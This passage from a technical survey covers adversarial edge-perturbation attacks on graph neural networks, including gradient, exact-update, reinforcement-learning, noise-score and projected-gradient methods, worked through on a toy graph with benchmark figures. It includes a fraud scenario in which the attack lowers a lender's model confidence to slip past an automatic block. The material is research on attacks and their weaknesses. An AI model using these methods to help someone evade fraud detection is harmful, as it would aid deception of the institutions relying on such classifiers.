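The method did much worse when the network had to classify whole graphs. Dai and colleagues suggest that the cause was the final pooling step, which combines all the nodes into one summary of the graph. During backpropagation, this step spreads the gradient over every node, so most pairs get similar values. Node classification has no such step, so the gradients for the few pairs that matter to the target stand out.

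### Where the gradient misleads

We add a fifth node, z, to the four-node graph. It has no links, and its own features give it a score of −1, like u and w. The target t still starts at 0.5 because of its neighbour a. For each flip, the table compares the gradient's predicted change in t's score with the actual change.

| Flip | Predicted change | True change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
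| Add t–z | −1.31 | −0.500 | 0 |
| Add t–u | −1.00 | −0.518 | −0.018 |
| Add a–z | −0.60 | −0.326 | 0.174 |
| Add a–u | −0.50 | −0.296 | 0.204 |
| Delete t–a | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

These figures are for whole edges, with both entries of the adjacency matrix changing together. FGA's averaging halves the predictions but keeps their order. Using the loss instead of the score also keeps the order because, in a network with two classes, the loss gradient is the score gradient multiplied by −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, and this factor is the same for every pair.

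FGA would therefore add t–z, which brings t's score to exactly zero and ties the two classes. With a budget of one edge, the attack fails even though adding t–u would have changed the label.

The error comes, as before, from the rise in degrees as the link strengthens. When the link to z starts to form, the GCN scales z's message by 1/√(2 × 1), or 0.71. At full strength, it scales the message by 1/√(3 × 2), or 0.41. The same figures for u are 0.50 and 0.33. The gradient therefore overstates the effect of both links, but more so for z. It also doesn't account for how much of t–u's effect remains at full strength, because u also passes on w's features, while z has no other neighbors.

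For an added edge, the scaling at the start exceeds the final scaling by a factor of

√((1 + 1/d̃ₜ)(1 + 1/d̃ᵥ))

where d̃ₜ and d̃ᵥ are the degrees plus one of the target and the new neighbour before the attack. If both have nine neighbours, the factor is only 1.1. If the target has one neighbour and the new node has none, it is 1.73. The estimate is worst for poorly connected nodes, which are also the ones that a single edge is most likely to affect.

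This refines a conclusion in *DeepInsight*, where Zhu, Shan and colleagues show that the gradient for a pair of nodes is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of their degrees. They infer that GradArgmax tends to attack nodes with few links. This preference is partly justified, because low-degree neighbours carry more weight in a GCN. However, the gradient exaggerates their advantage and can rank an isolated node above a slightly better-connected one that would do more harm.

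The gradient fails in a different way for deletions. It is zero for t–a, although deleting that edge removes t's entire score. Weakening the edge slightly passes less of a's features to t, but it also lowers the degrees of t and a, which raises the weight of what still arrives. At full strength, these two effects cancel exactly. At half strength, a's weight on t is still 0.44, compared with 0.50 at full strength. Most of the damage happens below half strength, so the gradient at full strength does not reflect it.

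The gradient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that z's features gave it a score of +0.35, mildly in favour of t's correct class. The gradient predicts that linking z to t would raise t's score by 0.12, but the link would actually lower it by 0.04. A weak link to z would raise t's score, but a full link gives less benefit than the slope suggests and still dilutes the contribution of a, which supports the correct class more strongly. The predicted and true effects have opposite signs whenever z's score is between about 0.24 and 0.47.

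Zügner and colleagues found similar errors in practice. They plotted the gradient against the actual change in the loss for changes to entries of A, and reported that the gradient was often a poor approximation and sometimes had the wrong sign. They gave this as the reason that a gradient attack adapted from image classification did worse than Nettack, which computes the change in its surrogate's loss exactly. Each attack had a budget of the target's degree plus two. A GCN retrained on the attacked graph still correctly classified 3% of the targets in Cora after the gradient attack and 1% after Nettack. In a graph of links between political blogs, the figures were 41% and 6%.

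In contrast, Chen, Wu and colleagues found that FGA did better than Nettack on all three graphs on which they attacked a GCN. Several differences could explain this. FGA takes its gradients from a full GCN, while Nettack plans its attack on a network without ReLU. Nettack also rejects edges that would noticeably change the graph's degree distribution, and FGA does not. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the gradient's approximation error, and in both the authors' own method performed better.

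### Averaging the gradient along a path

One way to repair the estimate is to measure the slope at several strengths instead of one. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this with integrated gradients, a technique that researchers first used to explain which parts of an image a network relies on. The paper motivates it with a network made of a single ReLU. When the input goes from 0 to 1, the output also goes from 0 to 1, but software computes the gradient at the starting point as 0. The same can happen in a GCN when an entry in a node's intermediate list is negative. ReLU sets the entry to zero and the gradient through it is zero, even if adding a whole edge would make the entry positive.

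The integrated gradient of a pair is the average of its gradient along a path from one state of the graph to another, multiplied by the change in the pair's adjacency matrix entry. If the path changes only that pair, from absent to present, the result equals the true effect of the edge, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A computer has to approximate the average by sampling points on the path. With 20 evenly spaced points, the last at full strength, the integrated gradients for t–z and t–u are −0.47 and −0.50, close to the true values and in the right order.

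But doing this one pair at a time takes 20 gradient calculations per pair to approximate a number that one ordinary run of the network gives exactly. Wu and colleagues save work by using one path for all the pairs. For deletions, the path starts at a graph with no links and strengthens all the real ones together. For additions, it runs between the real graph and a graph in which every node is linked to every other. Each calculation then gives a gradient for every pair, so the method takes about 20 times as much computation as FGA's first step, however many candidates there are.

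The exact guarantee no longer holds when all pairs share a path. Integrated gradients then divide the total difference between two very different graphs among the pairs, and a pair's share need not equal the effect of flipping it alone. The path for additions is especially artificial because one end is a fully linked graph, where a GCN gives every node the same average of all the features and so the same prediction. Gradients near that end come from a model that behaves very differently than it does on the graph under attack.

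Wu and colleagues checked their approximation against brute force in the neighbourhood of one target. They removed one edge at a time, recorded the change in the probability of the predicted class, and compared it with the ordinary and integrated gradients. Most edges were unimportant. The ordinary gradient gave some importance to nearly all of them, whereas the integrated gradient with 20 steps agreed with brute force. Because they only removed existing edges, they tested the path for deletions but not the path for additions, which are usually the most damaging flips.

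They also ran full attacks using JSMA, a method that uses the derivatives of the network's output probabilities instead of the derivatives of its loss. The table shows how many of 100 randomly chosen nodes the GCN still classified correctly afterwards.

| Graph | Ordinary gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4 | 0 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 1 |
| Political blogs | 4 | 1 |

The integrated version did better each time, but by at most five nodes, because ordinary gradients left little room for improvement. Wu and colleagues found that the same number of steps did not suit every node, and they increased it for targets with small margins until the results stopped changing.

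### Adding momentum

A different problem arises when the attacker flips several edges in turn. FGA takes the best-looking edge at each step, and a sequence of such choices can end in a worse place than a more patient search would have reached. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *MGA*, address this by borrowing momentum from the training of neural networks, where it smooths the path of gradient descent by carrying over part of each earlier step. At step k, their Momentum Gradient Attack replaces the gradient with

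mₖ = μ · mₖ₋₁ + gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₁

where gₖ is the matrix of averaged gradients on the current graph, ‖gₖ‖₁ is a measure of its size that puts different steps on the same scale, and μ is a decay factor, which they set to 0.5. The attack then flips the pair with the largest absolute value in mₖ. A pair that looked harmful in earlier steps thus gets some credit for it later.

Momentum affects the choice only from the second edge onwards, because the first step has no earlier gradient and m₁ = g₁. With a budget of one edge, MGA therefore ranks the pairs exactly as FGA does, with the same errors, and would choose t–z in the five-node graph.

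With larger budgets, MGA's reported gains over FGA are large. In direct attacks on a GCN with a budget of 20 links, MGA changed an average of 1.85 links per target in Cora, compared with 3.21 for FGA. In the political blogs network, the averages were 3.74 and 8.82. Failed attacks counted as 20. But the FGA figures are identical to those that Chen, Wu and colleagues published two years earlier. If MGA was tested on newly trained networks and newly selected targets, some of the difference may come from those changes rather than from momentum.

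### Restricting the calculation to a subgraph

The remaining obstacle is the memory needed to store every pair. Reddit, a graph of online discussions used by Li and colleagues, has 232,965 nodes, and its full adjacency matrix would take more than 200 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Li and colleagues observe that nearly all of this memory is unnecessary when the attack has one target. A two-layer network's output for t depends only on nodes up to two steps away, so their Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA) works on the subgraph of those nodes and the edges among them.

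That subgraph alone would allow hardly any harmful additions, because its nodes are already close to the target. SGA therefore adds candidates from outside it. It finds the class with the highest predicted probability for t after the correct one, then computes the gradient for linking t to each node of that class. In a graph with seven classes, these are about a seventh of all nodes. SGA keeps the ones with the largest gradients, as many as the budget allows.

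The remaining steps are similar to FGA's. The attack flips the pair with the largest gradient in the direction of a possible change, updates the subgraph, and repeats. If the flip adds a link to a node outside the subgraph, that node's neighbours may be within two steps of the target, and SGA adds those that are to the subgraph. SGA uses a linear surrogate like Nettack's, which takes little compute to train.

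For a direct attack with one edge, Li and colleagues estimate the size of the subgraph as the square of the average degree, plus one candidate edge. That is about 21 edges for Pubmed, which has 44,324. The estimate is probably too low for many targets, because a single neighbour with hundreds of links adds them all to the subgraph. SGA was still up to 1,976 times as fast as Nettack in direct attacks on Pubmed, and up to 5,753 times as fast in indirect attacks.

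These savings do not improve accuracy, and with a budget of one they remove a safeguard, because SGA keeps only the outside node with the largest gradient. In the five-node graph this is z, so the attack drops u before its final comparison. The gradient for t–u is also smaller in the subgraph than in the full graph. The subgraph does not yet contain w when SGA ranks the outside nodes, so the calculation leaves out the features that w would send through u.

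Networks often give the predicted class a probability of almost 1 and every other class a probability of almost 0. The gradient then vanishes, and the attack cannot use it to rank pairs of nodes. To avoid this, Li and colleagues divide the network's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

How much this scaling should help depends on the loss. With two classes, the gradient of FGA's loss contains the factor of one minus the probability of the correct class, so it shrinks towards zero as confidence grows. It shrinks equally for every pair, so their order stays the same until the numbers become too small for the computer to distinguish. SGA uses the log-probability of the runner-up minus that of the correct class. In exact arithmetic the softmax cancels out of this difference, and dividing the scores by a constant cannot change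 which pair comes first. The scaling can therefore only correct for rounding, by stopping the computer from storing a probability as exactly 0 or 1.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the label

The attack in *The Confidence Trap* uses the same gradient to make a GNN's confidence misleading without changing its predicted labels. Suppose a lender automatically blocks customers whom its model labels fraudulent with at least 90% confidence, and sends less certain cases to a human reviewer. If the attack lowers the model's confidence in a fraudster's label from 99% to 60%, the fraudster avoids the automatic block, but the label and the model's accuracy stay the same.

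The paper measures the damage with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If accuracy matches confidence in every group, such as 80% accuracy at 80% confidence, the ECE is zero. An underconfidence attack lowers the confidence of predictions, and an overconfidence attack raises it.

The simplest version runs FGA with a new objective. To create underconfidence, it looks for the edge at the target node that most reduces the gap between the two most likely classes, and it stops if the label changes. This worked for only 76 of 100 nodes, often because the first edge flip made the second most likely class the most likely one. Overshooting doesn't matter to an attacker who wants a wrong label, but here it makes the attack fail, so errors in the gradient matter more.

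The paper's own method, the Unified Graph Calibration Attack, makes four changes. It replaces the gap between the top two classes with the distance between the network's probabilities and a uniform distribution, so that the attack pushes all the classes towards equal probability. It multiplies each edge's gradient by the estimated margin after the flip, which lowers the rank of edges likely to change the label. If the label changes anyway, the attack switches temporarily to an objective that restores it. Finally, it uses beam search, which keeps several altered graphs at each step instead of only the best one. The method kept the label for all 100 nodes and reduced confidence by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.29 for FGA and 0.24 for random flips.

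The margin estimate comes from the same gradient, so it has the same bias. In the five-node graph, the predicted score after adding t–z is −0.81, and the attack would record the edge as one that changes the label. The true score is zero, which gives each class a probability of one half, so no edge could be better for an underconfidence attack on t.

The measured damage is moderate. On a GCN for Cora calibrated with temperature scaling, a common method that rescales the scores before the softmax, the full attack produced an ECE of 0.089, compared with 0.048 for the FGA version. An ideal attack would reduce the confidence of every prediction to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, without changing any labels. The ECE would then equal the accuracy minus 1/K, or about 0.66 for a model that is 80% accurate on seven classes. The attack falls far short of that limit because it can change at most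 a handful of edges per target, and each edge must be either present or absent.

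## Scoring candidate edges exactly, by trial or by simple rules

Gradient scores for edges are inaccurate because they extrapolate from the effect of a very weak link to that of a full one. Adding the full link to the graph and recalculating the target's score avoids this error but takes longer, because a target in Cora has 2,707 possible flips of its own and each needs a separate calculation. Some attacks speed up this calculation, some replace it with queries to the model, and some skip it and rank edges by a rule.

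### Nettack's exact update

Nettack uses the linear surrogate described earlier, whose class scores are Â²XW. Zügner and colleagues train the surrogate on the unaltered graph and then keep W fixed. An edge flip changes neither X nor W, so they calculate XW once and reuse it. They leave out the softmax because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two raw scores. The target's scores are its row of Â² multiplied by XW, and only that row changes between candidate edges.

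Zügner and colleagues prove that each entry of the row can be updated in a fixed number of steps, without multiplying any matrices. Suppose the attacker flips the pair (m, n). Write a for an entry of the adjacency matrix, ã for the same entry when every node also has a link to itself, and a prime for any value after the flip. The new weight of node j on the target t is

(Â′²)ₜⱼ = 1/√(d̃′ₜ d̃′ⱼ) × [ √(d̃ₜ d̃ⱼ) (Â²)ₜⱼ − ãₜⱼ/d̃ₜ − aₜⱼ/d̃ⱼ + ã′ₜⱼ/d̃′ₜ + a′ₜⱼ/d̃′ⱼ − aₜₘaₘⱼ/d̃ₘ − aₜₙaₙⱼ/d̃ₙ + a′ₜₘa′ₘⱼ/d̃′ₘ + a′ₜₙa′ₙⱼ/d̃′ₙ ]

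The term √(d̃ₜ d̃ⱼ)(Â²)ₜⱼ undoes the old scaling by degree, which leaves the sum of 1/d̃ₖ over all intermediate nodes k between j and t. The four terms with a single a or ã replace the old contributions of t and j as intermediate nodes with the new ones. The four terms with a product do the same for m and n. The product aₜₘaₘⱼ is 1 only if m is a neighbour of both t and j, so most of these terms are zero. No other intermediate node needs an update, because the flip changes only the degrees of m and n. The factor in front then applies the scaling for the new degrees.

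In the four-node graph, before t–u is added, the sum over stepping stones for a's weight on t is 1/2 + 1/2, with one half each for t and a. Adding t–u raises the degree of t, so its term falls to 1/3 and the sum falls to 0.833. Dividing by √(3 × 2) gives a weight of 0.340, as in the earlier table. For w, the old sum is zero. The new edge makes u a stepping stone, which adds a term of 1/3, and dividing by the same √(3 × 2) gives a weight of 0.136.

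A full attack repeats this for every candidate:

1. Train the surrogate and compute XW.
2. List the flips that the attacker may make, leaving out any that would noticeably distort the graph's degree distribution.
3. For each flip, update the target's row, multiply it by XW, and subtract the correct class's score from the highest score of any other class.
4. Find the best feature change in the same way, and make whichever change gives the largest result.
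5. Repeat on the altered graph until the budget runs out.

Step 4 takes very little computation because the gradient is exact for features. The surrogate's scores are linear in X, so once the attacker has chosen which wrong class to aim for, changing one word of one paper shifts the margin by that paper's weight on t multiplied by the word's class weights. The gradient fails for edges because they enter through Â², which is not linear in A.

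With the isolated node z included, the toy graph has ten possible flips. Adding t–u brings the target's score to −0.018, and adding t–w does the same because u and w are interchangeable. Every other flip leaves the score at 0 or above. Nettack therefore picks t–u or t–w and changes the label, whereas FGA picked t–z and failed to change it.

Zügner and colleagues give the running time as proportional to

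Δ × |𝒜| × (N × h + D)

where 𝒜 is the set of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes in the graph, h the number of nodes within two steps of the target, and D the number of features. In a direct attack with one edge, Δ and |𝒜| are both 1. The attack then considers up to N partners for the target, updates about h entries for each, and checks D features. This grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, but on a large graph it is still slow.

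### What the linear surrogate loses

With a budget of one edge and no feature changes, Nettack exhaustively searches the candidate edges using a simplified surrogate model. Its scores are exact for the surrogate, so any mistake comes from differences between the surrogate and the model under attack.

The most obvious difference is ReLU, which can prevent part of the damage predicted by the linear calculation. Suppose one candidate edge would subtract 0.4 from an entry of 0.3 that supports the correct class, and another would subtract 0.35 from a much larger one. Nettack ranks the first edge higher, but ReLU limits its damage to 0.3, so the second does more harm to a GCN.

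The surrogate's weights also differ from the real model's, because the attacker trains the surrogate separately and a poisoning attack changes the graph on which the real model then trains. Zügner and colleagues concluded that the surrogate is a good enough substitute, because their direct attacks still worked on almost every target after retraining. But their budget was the target's degree plus two, so a later edge could make up for one that had less effect than the surrogate predicted, which is impossible in a single-edge attack.

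Nettack's linear surrogate seems to work less well on heterophilous graphs. Ngo and colleagues ranked seven attacks on GNNs without defences, and Nettack had the best average rank on the homophilous graphs but the second worst on Squirrel and Chameleon. FGA, which takes its gradients from a full GCN, ranked first on those two. They do not explain the reversal. The linear surrogate may fit such graphs poorly, or Nettack's limit on changes to the degree distribution may rule out the most harmful edges.

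### Trying every edge

Exhaustive search runs the actual model on every candidate flip, so it needs no surrogate. The attacker flips one edge, records the target's margin on the altered graph, undoes the flip and moves on to the next. If the model's weights are fixed, the flip that gives the lowest margin is by definition the best single-edge attack. If no flip brings the margin below zero, no single-edge attack can change the target's label.

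Exhaustive search is therefore the benchmark for every other method. When a faster attack fails on a target, its success rate alone cannot show whether the attack chose badly or the target has no harmful edge. For this reason, Dai and colleagues checked their own attacks against an exhaustive search over the deletions they allowed. Such a search is a benchmark only for the flips it covers, however. Theirs measures the most that deleting one nearby edge can do, which is much less than adding one can do.

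The search is feasible on a small graph, and the structure of the GCN reduces the computation further. A flip can affect a two-layer network's output for t only if at least one of its ends lies within two steps of t, because otherwise it changes none of the degrees or links on any two-step route to t. If 31 papers lie within two steps of t, counting t itself, only about 83,000 of Cora's 3.67 million pairs can matter. The attacker can skip the rest because flipping them leaves the output for t unchanged.

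Testing candidates by trial takes much longer in a poisoning attack, because the attacker has to train a new model for each one. The surrogate models in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark took about a second each to set up on Cora. At that speed, testing the 2,707 flips that touch one target would take 45 minutes, and testing all 3.67 million would take six weeks. The results would also be less certain, because two training runs on the same graph can give different weights, and a flip that changes the label after one run may not change it after another. The attacker would therefore have to average over several runs.

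Exhaustive search needs only the model's output, not its gradients or weights, so a black-box attacker could in principle use it. But the fraudster from the earlier example would have to apply for credit 2,707 times, with a different connection each time. Attackers who can only query a model need a method that learns from fewer outputs, or from outputs for other people.

### Learning from the model's answers

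Dai and colleagues propose two methods for this situation. One is a genetic algorithm, which uses the model's confidence in the target's label. It keeps a population of altered graphs (100 in their experiments), scores each by the model's loss on the target, and builds the next generation from the better-scoring graphs by crossover and mutation. Crossover combines two graphs into a new one that keeps the edges they share and a random selection of the edges that only one of them has. In mutation, each edge that the attack has altered may have one end moved to another node. The algorithm runs for ten generations, or roughly 1,000 queries per target.

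Crossover helps a genetic algorithm when combining harmful edges from two parents gives a better attack, but a budget of one edge leaves nothing to combine. If one parent deletes edge e and the other deletes edge f, a child that deletes only one of them copies a parent, a child that deletes both exceeds the budget, and a child that deletes neither is not an attack. Only mutation can produce a new candidate, and it replaces an end of the edge without considering which replacements look promising. The genetic algorithm is then little better than trying random edges and keeping the best.

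The genetic algorithm did not save queries in Dai and colleagues' main experiments either. A paper with four links, whose neighbours also have four links each, has 16 edges within two steps, so an exhaustive search over deletions needs only 16 queries. The algorithm would make more sense for larger budgets, where exhaustive search is impossible. It fails when the model returns only a label, because nearly every graph in the population then gets the same score.

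Their other method, RL-S2V, can learn from labels alone. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The program takes a graph and a target node, flips an edge, and receives +1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 otherwise. If the model's confidence is available, the loss can serve as the reward. The program learns a Q-function, which estimates the reward each choice will lead to, and makes the choice with the highest estimate.

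Scoring every pair of nodes in Cora would take about 7.3 million estimates, so Dai and colleagues split the choice in two. One Q-function scores every node as the first end of the edge, and another scores every node as the second end, given the first. This takes 2 × 2,708, or 5,416, estimates. The two functions are linked because the value of a first end is the value of the best edge that starts there. With a budget of one edge, the value of the complete edge is the reward, so the program learns to predict the outcome of every flip and picks the flip with the best prediction, without the multi-step planning that reinforcement learning is designed for.

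The Q-functions are small GNNs that score a node from its features, its neighbours, and a summary of the target's surroundings. They use the same weights for every target, so a policy learned on some nodes can pick edges for others. Dai and colleagues tested this by letting RL-S2V query the model about one set of nodes and then attack a second set without any queries. On the second set, RL-S2V did 55% to 93% of the damage possible with exhaustive search, depending on the graph, compared with 15% to 46% for random deletions.

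The result matters for the lender because a fraudster could study the model through other people's applications and never submit a trial application of their own. The policy depends on the model making similar mistakes on similar nodes, so it should fail when the new targets differ from those in training, or when the lender retrains the model and its mistakes change. These experiments also made the policy's task easier, because it only had to find the best of a few nearby deletions. Choosing one addition from 2,700 candidates is a harder prediction problem.

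### Ranking by noise

A rule avoids both the repeated runs and the queries by estimating harm from a few properties of each candidate. The noise score of Fang and colleagues is the closest to the GCN's own arithmetic. It covers only added edges. For a target t and a node v not yet linked to it, the score is

N(t, v) = −Σᵢ pₜᵢ log pᵥᵢ / √(d̃ᵥ + 1)

where pₜᵢ and pᵥᵢ are the probabilities of class i that a surrogate GCN gives to the two nodes on the unaltered graph. The numerator is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, which is large when v's prediction gives little probability to the classes that t's prediction favours. The denominator is the part of the new link's scaling that depends on v. The part that depends on t is the same for every candidate, so the score leaves it out.

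Fang and colleagues also tried Euclidean and cosine distance as the measure of dissimilarity, but cross-entropy worked best overall. The logarithm in cross-entropy is a likely reason. A GCN mixes scores that have no upper limit, and two nodes with very different scores may have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000000001 for t's class. The difference between these probabilities has almost no effect on a distance measure, but the logarithm of the second is three times as large in magnitude.

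The simplest attack built on the score, called NGA, adds the edge with the highest value. In the toy graph, it makes the same mistake as the gradient. The surrogate gives u and z the same prediction, so both have a dissimilarity to t of 0.936. Dividing by √3 for u and √2 for z gives 0.540 and 0.662, so the attack adds t–z, which leaves the target on the boundary. The score accounts for the new neighbour's degree but not for the other nodes' features that will reach the target through it, such as w's through u.

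A second attack, NMA, uses the score only to draw up a shortlist of five candidates for each edge in the budget. It then runs the surrogate GCN on each candidate and picks the one that most reduces the probability of the correct class. In the toy graph, the shortlist would include all three candidates, and the attack would find t–u or t–w. This works because the shortlist only needs to contain a good edge, in any position, and there are often several good edges. For one Cora paper that Fang and colleagues examined, the best added edge lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.325, the second best by 0.320 and the fifth best by 0.306.

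With a budget equal to the target's degree, NMA took an average of 1.4 seconds per target on Pubmed, compared with 31 seconds for Nettack. NMA also had a higher success rate against a GCN on all three graphs tested. The surrogate probably accounts for some of this advantage, because NMA uses a GCN with ReLU and Nettack uses a linear network.

SGA considers only nodes from the class that the model ranks second for the target, but just 31% of the nodes that NMA chose in Cora came from that class. SGA may therefore discard many harmful candidates, although the figure partly reflects NMA's objective. An edge to the second-ranked class helps to reduce the margin by lowering the correct class's score and raising its closest rival's, but NMA's objective does not count the rise in the rival's score.

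The score should fail on heterophilous graphs, because it assumes that a dissimilar neighbour does harm. It should also fail when the target is easier to attack by deleting an edge, and when the surrogate's predictions are wrong. Fang and colleagues also limit their claims to homophilous graphs, but their reason is that traditional GNNs such as the GCN usually perform poorly on heterophilous ones.

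### Structural groups and the degree rule

GOttack, presented by Alom and colleagues at ICLR in 2025, selects candidates by their position in the graph. It uses orbits, groups of positions that can be swapped without changing the shape of a small subgraph. In a chain of three nodes, the two ends belong to one orbit and the middle node to another. Nodes in similar orbits play similar structural roles. According to Ngo and colleagues, GOttack limits its search to flips involving selected groups and compares them by a surrogate's loss, as Nettack does for all flips. GOttack took less than half as long as Nettack on Cora and Pubmed.

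The toy graph shows a limitation of the idea. Without z, the graph is two separate pairs of linked nodes, so t, a, u and w all have the same structural role. Linking t to u changes t's label, but linking t to another node like a would have raised its score. An attacker can infer from structure how much weight a new neighbour will have, but not whether its features support the right class. GOttack relies on the surrogate to judge the features, so it should fail when the best partner lies outside the groups it selected.

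Ngo and colleagues' own baseline, L¹D-RND, goes further and uses no model at all. It needs only the edges and the features. For each flip, it decides at random whether to add or delete:

- To add, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree.
- To delete, it draws a random sample of the target's neighbours. For each, it sums the absolute feature values of the neighbour and of everything linked to it, and it cuts the link to the neighbour with the largest sum.

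The rule prefers high-degree partners, even though a GCN gives them less weight. Ngo and colleagues argue that a well-connected node carries information from more of the graph, but this helps the attacker only if most of the node's neighbours favour a wrong class. The rule does not check classes, so it may link the target to a node of its own class. About half of its attempts are also deletions, which are usually weaker than additions. In the toy graph, the rule succeeds if it adds an edge and its sample includes u or w, because both have a higher degree than z.

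As expected, L¹D-RND had the worst average rank of the seven attacks on ordinary GNNs for homophilous graphs. It ranked much higher on heterophilous graphs and against several defended models. Ngo and colleagues suggest that many defences are designed to counter the edges that optimised attacks tend to select, and so miss cruder changes. L¹D-RND also beat purely random edge changes in 84% of settings, so its degree and feature rules do help.

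It is clearly fast. The table gives the seconds each attack took to choose one edge for one target in Ngo and colleagues' measurements, excluding surrogate training. OGB-arXiv is a citation graph of 169,343 computer-science papers.

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| FGA | 0.005 | 0.28 | out of memory |
| SGA | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| GOttack | 0.15 | 2.9 | 615 |
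| Nettack | 0.37 | 8.0 | 1,256 |

On the largest graph, Nettack took 21 minutes to choose one edge. It scores each candidate quickly, but it considers every possible partner for the target. SGA, which works on a small subgraph, is the only attack in the table that uses a model and remains practical at that size.

### Spectral scores and explanations

*SEA* (Wang, 2025) scores edges by how strongly the trained model distorts the distance between their ends, without choosing an edge for a particular target. The model computes a list of numbers for each node, and the method links every node to the 50 others with the most similar lists. It then compares this output graph with a graph of the inputs, using the eigenvectors of their Laplacians, which are matrices that record how nodes are connected. An edge gets a high score if its ends are close in the input graph but far apart in the output graph.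 The idea is that small changes to such an edge are likely to have large effects.

Wang used the scores to double the weight of the top 10% of Cora's edges, more than 500. This lowered a GCN's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, while doubling randomly chosen edges raised it slightly. The ranking therefore contains some information about which edges matter, but the effect is small for so many changes. The attack only reweights existing edges, so it cannot bring in evidence from a node that was not already connected to the target. In the four-node graph, doubling the link t–a lowers t's score only from 0.5 to 0.444. The edge scores are also not specific to a target node, so an edge that the model is sensitive to in general may be irrelevant to the node that the attacker wants to change.

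Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani (2023), in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, use tools designed to explain a GNN's predictions. One of them, GNNExplainer, gives every edge a score between 0 and 1 and adjusts the scores until the high-scoring edges carry as much information as possible about the prediction. Chanda and colleagues run an explainer for every node and combine the results to find the most important nodes in the graph. They then add edges between important nodes of different classes and delete edges between important nodes of the same class. Additions did more harm than deletions. The attack requires full access to the model and is meant to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

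An explanation of one target's label could guide a single-edge attack, but mainly towards a deletion, because an explainer rates the existing edges that led to the prediction. In the four-node graph, an explainer would give its highest rating to t–a, but deleting that edge is not enough to change the label. Like the gradient methods, GNNExplainer treats edges as fractional while it adjusts its ratings, so an edge's rating may not match the effect of removing it completely.

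## Searching for several edges at once and for the smallest sufficient set

With a budget of one edge, an attacker can try every candidate and keep the best. This soon becomes impractical with larger budgets. For a direct attack on one paper in the Cora citation graph, there are 3.66 million ways to choose two edge flips and 3.3 billion ways to choose three. FGA and Nettack avoid searching all these combinations by choosing flips greedily, one at a time.

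### Where greedy choice fails

A greedy attack can miss the best pair of edges even if it scores every single flip exactly. Suppose the network gives a theory paper raw scores of 1.0 for theory, 0.5 for neural networks and 0.3 for genetic algorithms, and, for simplicity, that each new link raises only one score. Linking to the best neural-networks paper would add 0.3 to the neural-networks score, and linking to the next best would add 0.1. Links to two genetic-algorithms papers would each add 0.4 to the genetic-algorithms score.

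A greedy attack that minimises the margin first links to the best neural-networks paper, because that cuts the margin from 0.5 to 0.2, while a genetic-algorithms paper would cut it only to 0.3. The best second link is the other neural-networks paper, which leaves a margin of 0.1, so the attack fails. Linking to both genetic-algorithms papers would have raised the genetic-algorithms score to 1.1 and changed the label. The greedy attack misses this pair because the margin counts only the strongest rival class, so it reflects only half the effect of the first genetic-algorithms link.

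Flips also interact inside the network, because each one changes node degrees that affect the weights of the others. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found many pairs of edges whose joint effect on the loss differed from their separate effects. For some pairs, each flip alone lowered the loss, which helps the defender, but the two together raised it, so a greedy attack would never make the first flip.

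### Fractional flips and a projection

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, put off the choice of edges until the end. Their attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising under a constraint. It gives each possible flip a value s between 0 and 1, so that an absent link with s = 0.3 has a strength of 0.3 and an existing link with s = 0.3 has a strength of 0.7. It then adjusts all the values together:

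1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to every value, and move each value a step in the direction that does more damage.
2. Project the values back into the budget, so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their total is at most Δ.
3. Repeat, 200 times in their experiments.
4. Treat each final value as a probability and draw 20 random sets of whole flips. Discard the sets that exceed the budget, run the network on the others, and keep the most damaging.

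The projection subtracts the same amount μ from every value and clips the results to between 0 and 1. Suppose the budget is 2 and a gradient step has produced the values 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Clipping alone leaves a total of 2.6, which is over the budget. With μ = 0.25, the values become 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 2. A flip therefore keeps its value only if its gradient is large enough to make up for the subtraction, and a flip with a high value early on can lose it later when others work better in combination.

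The best fractional answer can be much better than any whole edge. In the five-node graph, with a budget of one, linking t to each of u, w and z at one-third strength lowers t's score to −0.140, while the best whole edge lowers it only to −0.018. Weak links do more damage for their size because they raise the degrees less and so are diluted less. In its last step, the attack draws whole edges at random and runs the network on them before it chooses. If the search ended at this fractional answer, each draw would have a 30% chance of containing t–u alone or t–w alone, so 20 draws would almost certainly find an edge that changes the label, which FGA failed to do.

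Xu and colleagues used PGD to lower a GCN's accuracy over a whole graph, changing at most 5% of the edges and keeping the GCN's weights fixed. On Cora, the share of test papers the GCN misclassified rose from 18.2% to 25.2% with a greedy attack and to 28.0% with PGD. On Citeseer, it rose from 28.9% to 34.6% with the greedy attack and to 36.0% with PGD. But a greedy attack did more damage than PGD when Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, allowed changes to 10% of the edges of Cora-ML. A GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 64.1% with the greedy attack and to 66.2% with PGD. With one edge per target, there is no combination of edges to find, and PGD and Nettack did about equally well on Cora in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark.

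### Searching a random block of edges

Like GradArgmax, PGD needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, so it scales badly. Geisler and colleagues estimate that attacking Pubmed this way takes about 20 gigabytes of memory.

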